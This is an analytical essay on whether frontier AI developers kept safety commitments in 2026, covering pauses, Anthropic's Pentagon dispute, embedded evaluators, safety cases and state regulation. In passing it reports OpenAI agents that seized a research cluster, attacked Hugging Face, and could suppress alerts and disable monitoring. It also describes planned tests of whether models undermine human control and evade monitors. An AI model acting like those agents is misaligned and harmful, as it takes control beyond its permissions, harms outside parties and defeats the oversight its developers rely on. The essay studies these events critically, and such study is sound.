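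Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) also reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted they would make up part of the lost time. He said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

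Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it, or somewhat less if smaller projects made up some of the time.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date, and that the company kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. But the post also gives a reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic disclosed it in a filing to prospective investors on 26 October, before its shares began trading, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing. The filing warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's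 progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei published his essay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

Tech Trenches also describes a longer delay that attracted less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. If that is accurate, Anthropic gave up more through this delay than through any of its pauses in the summer. However, a developer can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so it loses sales but doesn't necessarily fall behind technically.

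Less is known about Meta and Google. Early in the year, both let METR study their most capable internal models, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. By August every major developer had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios, and all the frontier companies had signed a letter about pacing their work. Signing required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what Meta or Google would stop doing.

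### Why did they stop?

OpenAI's conduct gives some support to the view that early procedures shape decisions in a crisis. The procedures that worked best, the Critical threshold in August and the expanded monitoring in September, specified what staff should look for and what to do when they found it. The plan that left staff to judge whether an observation mattered failed for seven weeks. The September case also suggests that a developer can adopt a useful routine quickly after a shock, without years of habit.

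Public exposure explains at most part of what developers did. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, a day before it connected its agents with Hugging Face, because it had found unusual activity in its own systems. Exposure may explain how long the later pauses lasted and how much the company said about them. By the autumn, politicians, customers and investors were paying attention, so even Anthropic's delay, which followed no incident, was decided under outside scrutiny.

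OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act. The agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, so they endangered its own property as well as other people. In the inequality from the first section, the incident raised *v*, the value the developer itself placed on the safeguard. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash might not ground them over an ambiguous study. Similarly, a developer's pause to repair its own systems is weak evidence that it would pause mainly to protect other people.

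Karnofsky forecast that no frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI restricted Astra because of such a policy, but the restrictions barely reduced computing use and delayed the release by only a few weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay was more significant, but its policy didn't require it. The forecast has therefore held as he worded it. Anyone who took it to mean that developers never slow down alone would have been wrong, since Anthropic did so without an incident to fix.

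The harsher theory, that developers keep up safety work only while it requires little sacrifice, fits the evidence less well. The decisions about Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and the delayed pretraining all look like real sacrifices. A defender can answer that each was temporary, that sales of other models continued, and that both companies had reputations to protect, but each added qualification makes the theory less useful for prediction. The evidence better fits a more modest version, in which developers will accept delays of several weeks, and sometimes a few months, when they believe they can recover.

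The rules developers propose for the whole industry show roughly how far they will restrain themselves alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. According to Tech Trenches, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed a shared limit on capabilities until developers can monitor their models better. The race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would predict this pattern.

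Some critics would consider even the longer wait far too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If he is right, even the most careful developer in the industry might stop for only a small fraction of the time needed.

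## Did stated limits hold against government pressure?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to lift its last limits on military use of its Claude models or lose its government business. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out much of its threat. Anthropic gave up a customer to keep a rule about what other people could do with its product, whereas the pauses of that summer mostly protected developers from their own models. Google and OpenAI had already dropped broader limits on military work without facing a comparable threat.

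### Two limits from a calmer time

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The terms were otherwise permissive, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

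The Department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. So the limits date from a calm period, when Anthropic sacrificed little by having them.

The limits were also only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. Outsiders can therefore check whether Anthropic kept the limits in its contracts, but not whether the Department obeyed them.

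### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department AI platform. The Department demanded that Anthropic replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

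Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new safety framework, which dropped the old general promise to pause, took effect. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Department's partners and other agencies from working with it. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

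Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that months of negotiations had reached an impasse over the two exceptions.

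The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing about who should set the rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. One of Anthropic's attempts to be flexible may have strengthened that suspicion. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He later cited this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve operations.

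The two sides kept negotiating after the public break. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked message to his staff and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition, but did not give up either limit.

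### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost little revenue from the government itself. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts brought in less than 1% of the company's revenue. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the $47 billion a year Anthropic was earning by May 2026.

The larger danger was that other customers would leave. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, reducing its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though it had an incentive to emphasise the harm in a lawsuit. A loss of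 $3 billion, for example, would be about 6% of a year's revenue at May's rate.

The government also had other ways to hurt Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company disabled them for all customers until the restrictions ended. Anthropic's prospectus for investors lists the restrictions among the government actions that could harm its business, but that doesn't show that officials imposed them to punish the company for its dispute with the Pentagon.

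Investors still backed the company. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had raised by going public.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them illegal in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and she saw no evidence in the record that the company would sabotage its own model. Her order left the Department free to choose another supplier.

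The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. It described the threat to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, on the majority's reading, this law doesn't require the supplier to have a hostile motive, and the Department only had to show a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

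The Anthropic ruling could make similar limits harder for every developer to keep. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

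Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved much of its work elsewhere. In September it was preparing to take all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 20 November Michael still called the company a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic, particularly on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws.

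### How Google and OpenAI changed their limits

In June 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google also decided not to renew its Maven contract. In February 2025 it removed both promises. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI, including AI that supported national security.

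OpenAI's usage policy banned all military use until January 2024, when the company replaced the ban with a general rule against harming people, which still prohibited developing weapons. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easier to understand and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to protect widely used software from hackers.

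On 27 February 2026, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in the leaked message to his staff, whose tone he later regretted. In July OpenAI said its defence contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

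If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that resemble the ones it punished Anthropic for keeping. The exact wording may matter a great deal, since a contract could ban only what is already illegal or let the Pentagon decide what counts as surveillance. But the similarity fits Judge Lin's finding that the government was punishing Anthropic mainly for arguing in public.

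| Company | Original limit | What happened to it | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed after nearly seven years | Competition and a growing defence market |
| OpenAI | No military use | Narrowed, then followed by defence contracts with specific limits | Demand for national security work |
| Anthropic | Several restrictions, including on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Offered to drop most, kept these two | Explicit threats with a deadline |

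### A sceptic's forecast

The dispute is also a test of the harsher theory that developers keep up safety work only while it requires little sacrifice. While the outcome was still uncertain, one proponent of the theory listed four likely results and two that would justify a better opinion of Anthropic.

| Result listed in advance | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expected: Anthropic keeps its terms and the partnership, then gives way under quiet pressure | No, the partnership broke down |
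| Expected: the government compels Anthropic to comply, and most staff stay | No, the government threatened this but chose the designation |
| Expected: Anthropic gives in immediately | No |
| Expected: Anthropic refuses and the government destroys it | No, the company survived and went public |
| Better opinion: Anthropic keeps its terms and the partnership, with no later erosion | No |
| Better opinion: Anthropic loses the partnership at great cost but remains a frontier developer | Yes, except that the cost may not have been great |

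None of the four expected results occurred, and the last row is the closest match. The forecast put most of the probability on those four but gave no exact figures, so it can't be scored precisely. But suppose this result had a 10% chance if the harsher theory was true and a 40% chance if a more favourable view of Anthropic was true. Someone who had been 75% confident in the harsher theory, with the favourable view as the only alternative, should then drop to about 43%.

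A defender could reasonably reduce that adjustment because so little of Anthropic's revenue came from the Pentagon. The forecast also had no end date. The two sides could still reach an agreement that gradually weakens the limits, and Michael's email of 4 March shows they came close to one before.

### Why did Anthropic hold this limit but drop the promise to pause?

One difference is that the promise to pause put more of Anthropic's business at risk than the two limits did. Anthropic could refuse two uses and still sell Claude for everything else, but a pause might have required it to stop developing better models for years. Keeping that promise would also have meant making a difficult judgement about whether a model had become dangerous, then halting work already under way. The two limits required no such judgement, and Anthropic only had to decline to sign a new contract.

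But Google's pledge was also a rule about use, and Google dropped it, perhaps because it was broader than Anthropic's limits. The pledge ruled out a whole category of military work, so it cost Google more as that market grew. Anthropic's two remaining limits would have left it most of the market if the Pentagon had accepted them. Anthropic had already offered to give up its other limits, so the ones that lasted were those it cared about most.

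A developer can also keep a narrow rule in a contract more easily than it can get its models to follow that rule. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's models readily marked military targets in images for testers, although the company's October rules prohibit using Claude to build targeting software.

The limit on autonomous warfare may not be permanent either. Amodei defended it on the grounds that current models aren't reliable enough, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. If they become reliable enough, Anthropic could drop the limit without contradicting its stated reason. A government demand would then be a harder test of Anthropic's commitment.

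Having a visible opponent probably also helped Anthropic keep its limits. Hegseth set an exact deadline, so employees and journalists would have seen if the company gave in. Competitive pressure rarely comes with a deadline, and Google and OpenAI could choose when to change their policies. In the earlier inequality, the ultimatum raised *b*, the loss from breaking a promise. That can't have been its only effect, because a public quarrel also gave the government a reason to punish Anthropic more severely.

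The evidence for support from staff and customers is mixed. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that researchers it might want to hire approved of its position. Anthropic said that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But most of the customers who contacted it about the designation were frightened. Google made its pledge after a staff protest and later dropped it, so employees' support at one time doesn't guarantee that a limit will last.

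Anthropic took a much larger risk by refusing than its eventual losses suggest. In hindsight it could afford to refuse, because the government's direct business was so small. But when Amodei refused, Hegseth had already threatened to cut the company off from everyone affiliated with the Department, which might have included important suppliers and investors. Anthropic could, however, expect some protection from the courts, and Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month. A developer that pauses has no similar protection against the cost, because no court will stop a rival from releasing a better model.

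The best explanation for the difference is that the limit was narrow and Anthropic could afford to keep it. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will risk substantial losses to keep a specific limit, but much weaker evidence that it would stop developing its models for the same reasons.

A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic was protecting its own power. If it had given in, the government would have learned that it could control the company's models by threatening it. On this view, Anthropic refused because it expected to become much more powerful and wanted to answer to nobody. The suggestion that officials call Anthropic for permission fits this explanation, as does Hegseth's complaint about a veto.

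Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. These facts fit less well with the idea that it mainly wanted influence over the military, because a company with that aim had good reason to stay inside the military's classified systems. But any limit on how customers use a product gives the company some power over them, so we can't tell from the refusal alone whether Anthropic acted on principle or self-interest. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported a law that imposed the same two limits on every supplier and gave the company no authority to grant exceptions.

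## Will the record carry over to the period when AI does alignment research?

In the research window, a frontier developer may have AI systems that can do much of its research, no recent accident to react to, and a lead of only a few months over its nearest rival. It will have to decide how much of its AI labour to spend on alignment and how long to wait before it trains or uses a stronger model. No developer has faced quite that decision yet.

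The two choices depend on each other. Suppose making a new model safe takes as much work as all of a developer's AI systems can do in a month. The work takes five months if the developer gives alignment 20% of its AI labour, and two months if it gives 50%. A developer with a three-month lead would therefore have to give alignment at least a third of its AI labour to finish before its rival caught up. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the work divides neatly and people can check it as fast as AI systems produce it.

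### How much research do AI systems already do?

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, in mid-August, coding agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

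These figures measure effort, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI systems did 80% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only five times faster. Alignment research may hit this limit early, because people have good reason to check the work of systems they don't yet trust.

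OpenAI sorted its agents' work into phases such as writing code and analysing results, but it did not say how much of the work served alignment and how much served capabilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell how OpenAI is already dividing its agents' work between the two, which is the choice that matters most here.

OpenAI's stated condition for slowing down is also loose. The company says it will respond appropriately, which could include slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* is more specific. It requires safeguards if a model reaches a Critical threshold during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. But the company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends those safeguards. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only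 while the company believes it has a significant lead, so the promise may offer little protection when leads last only months.

### Where most of the safety work may fall

Some safety researchers think about 90% of the work that matters will happen in the short period after a developer trains the first model that could cause a catastrophe and before it deploys that model internally. Until then, researchers can experiment only on weaker models, which are poor substitutes. Once the dangerous model exists, they expect each day of delay to cost perhaps a billion dollars. The developer may also have fewer safety researchers than the whole field has today, so their time will be extremely scarce.

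It would then be worth spending months now to save days or even hours later. The exact results of today's experiments may not carry over, but researchers will have a rough idea of which technique to try first, software they can reuse, and a sense of who is good at what.

Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was about $0.13 billion a day, so a delay cost of $1 billion a day must either be for a company with nearly eight times that revenue or include the value of staying ahead as well as lost sales. If the figure is right, a 30-day delay would cost $30 billion, and preparation that cut the delay to 20 days would save $10 billion. This is a reason to expect early work to matter even if developers keep none of their early promises, because it would reduce the cost of caution when they decide whether to delay.

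One objection is that a researcher who has learned the wrong lesson from experiments on a weaker model may overlook a fatal problem in the dangerous one, whereas someone with no preconceptions might have looked harder. Another is that the short period may have no clear beginning. A developer that keeps adding and replacing models in a larger system might realise only months later that the system had become dangerous. An if-then commitment would be little help, because nobody would know when its condition had been met.

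Other researchers hope to make better use of the period through coordination. Safety researchers at rival companies often know each other and have similar goals, and companies have less reason to hide safety results than results that would help a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. But such coordination depends on what employers allow. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

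AI labour could also help researchers get more done in the period. Suppose AI systems made safety research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for the next. Researchers would do 13 years' work in two. If they lost half of that to delays in adopting the new tools and to safety precautions, they would still do six and a half years' work. But the same systems could speed up work on capabilities, and it isn't clear how a developer could speed up one without the other.

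### What the 2026 pauses didn't test

The research window would differ from the summer of 2026 in at least four ways. What follows from them is mostly inference.

Delays might have to be much longer than past ones. Even Anthropic's delay of Mythos lasted only about four months, and alignment work might take longer than that and start again with each new model. The harm to a developer's competitive position would probably grow faster than the length of the delay, because a developer usually keeps its lead after stopping for two weeks but may lose it after four months.

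The decision would also be easier to hide. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate the July break-in, whatever OpenAI chose to say about it. If a developer puts a dangerous model to work on its own research too early, there may be no outside victim to complain. The developer is then less likely to be punished for dropping the safeguard, because those who could punish it don't find out. Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California notes that the company discovered agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

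In 2026 the US government largely let developers decide when to stop. CNBC reports that President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". A government that came to see automated research as the key to military power might behave very differently. It could forbid a pause, take control of the models, or make every developer stop at once. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will use severe threats. But that dispute was about how the military could use a finished product, so it is little evidence of what officials would demand while AI is doing alignment research.

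Finally, AI systems would take over work from the people who now maintain a company's safety habits. Imprinting and path dependence work partly through staff, who can object when a manager skips a safety review and, unlike AI systems, might resign in protest. Several OpenAI teams hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance has already fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. This probably saves time, but it gives people fewer chances to hear about a colleague's strange result.

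Safeguards in software should survive this change better, as long as the AI systems can't get around them. AI systems might also follow a safety rule more reliably than tired engineers do. But a developer could count on that only if the systems were already aligned, and it would be using them for alignment research because that work wasn't finished.

### Outsiders inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models, according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Both were responding to public alarm, but making the promises still required little sacrifice.

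Anthropic began to deliver within five weeks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* (Punto Informatico) reports that Anthropic's staff can tell the METR employees almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but it can't stop METR from publishing its analysis.

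Some of Anthropic's evaluators are less independent than others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, Accenture, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

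OpenAI took about nine weeks and offered less. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced pilots with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

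In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of these assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

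Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the same promise, which is consistent with its ranking above OpenAI in the AI Safety Index. This is only one promise, though, and OpenAI may still widen access.

Gyges is much more critical and doubts that METR can restrain even Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The last point is the most serious because METR can publish a damaging report, which may persuade employees to leave or legislators to act, but it can't stop a training run.

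None of OpenAI's four pilot assessments is about how the company divides AI labour between alignment and capabilities. Also, if a lead lasts three months, a report that takes four months will arrive too late to affect the decision, so evaluators would need permission to raise an alarm while a delay could still help.

### An argument before the training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has proposed making such cases for frontier training and says the outside assessments complement them.

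Apollo's work will test four claims that a safety case might include: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The claims support each other. For example, if monitors couldn't detect an attempt, the absence of known attempts would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

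Under an ordinary if-then commitment, a company doesn't have to act until someone shows that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the company to show that going ahead is safe. A safety case required before training starts also covers models that the public never sees.

But OpenAI would be judging its own argument. If the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic's biology results were, the company will have to either stop or accept a weaker argument, and during a race it will be tempted to accept it.

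### What regulators can do

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also regularly send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with this law and the EU AI Act, covers models the company has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally.

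New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Illinois's SB 315 as another transparency bill. Such measures depend heavily on what developers disclose, and they may not cover every company that matters. Lawfare notes that New York's law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. A well-funded start-up that used its models only for its own research might earn too little to fall under either law.

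| | Who could detect a breach | Who could punish it | How fast | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR and others working inside the company | Nobody directly, but METR can publish | When METR reports | Yes |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Four organisations, on agreed subjects | Nobody directly, but they can publish | After pilots lasting weeks or months | Yes, on those subjects |
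| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI, with outsiders testing some claims | OpenAI's own leaders | Potentially before training starts | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | State officials, from company reports and whistleblowers | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports within 15 days, penalties only through the courts | Partly |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State officials, mainly from company reports | Attorney general, up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Incident reports within 72 hours, once the law takes effect in January 2027 | Partly |
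| SB 315 (Illinois) | Mainly anyone who can check what developers disclose | State authorities | Depends on disclosure | Only as far as developers must disclose it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed deadline for a penalty | Mainly models on the European market |

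The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic earned $1 million about every 11 minutes in May 2026. The European maximum is larger, at 3% of a year's turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. If a pause cost a quarter of normal revenue, the threat of that fine could outweigh the revenue lost in a pause of up to about 44 days. But the Commission would calculate the fine from the previous year's turnover, so it would be less of a threat to a company growing very fast.

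California has also shown how long enforcement takes. The state served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

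*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents the attorney general cites, the total would be only $200,000, although the court could count many more. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up related profits, which could matter much more than the penalties.

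California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If so, the state struggled to get information even about a notorious incident with an outside victim. A secret decision about internal research would probably be harder to investigate, and a three-month lead would be over before a case like this reached court.

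When OpenAI restructured, attorneys general secured commitments about its safety decisions, including how quickly to resume training after an incident, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit is responsible for those decisions, but Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the company, argues that there are early signs the nonprofit isn't supervising it closely enough.

### Do developers expect to slow down alone?

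Developers' own proposals suggest that they don't expect the record to carry over. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as calling for preparations for a possible slowdown. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, which he called the key step for verifying any promises about pace.

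Anthropic had explained its reluctance in June, when it argued that a pause by one developer would only change who led. It wanted a system that would let developers in several countries slow down together and check that the others were doing so. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

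These statements are convenient for companies that want to keep going, because each can blame the others. But time inconsistency would also lead a sincere developer to want binding rules, and Amodei has asked for some that would restrict Anthropic too. The Decoder reports that he wants mandatory outside testing and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a government assessor might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five frontier labs to assess.

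Others, including Mark Zuckerberg, think a slowdown is unnecessary, and Trump does not want to impede an industry that is driving economic growth. Progress might also slow on its own if energy or chips run short. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no sign of it so far.

A stronger argument for carrying on is that automated research could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. If so, stopping too early would deprive alignment researchers of their most useful tools. OpenAI gives this argument as one reason for pursuing automated research, though it admits that safety may not keep pace. The argument is a good reason to build AI systems that can help with alignment, but it justifies racing on to stronger ones only if developers give alignment enough of the labour they already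 have.
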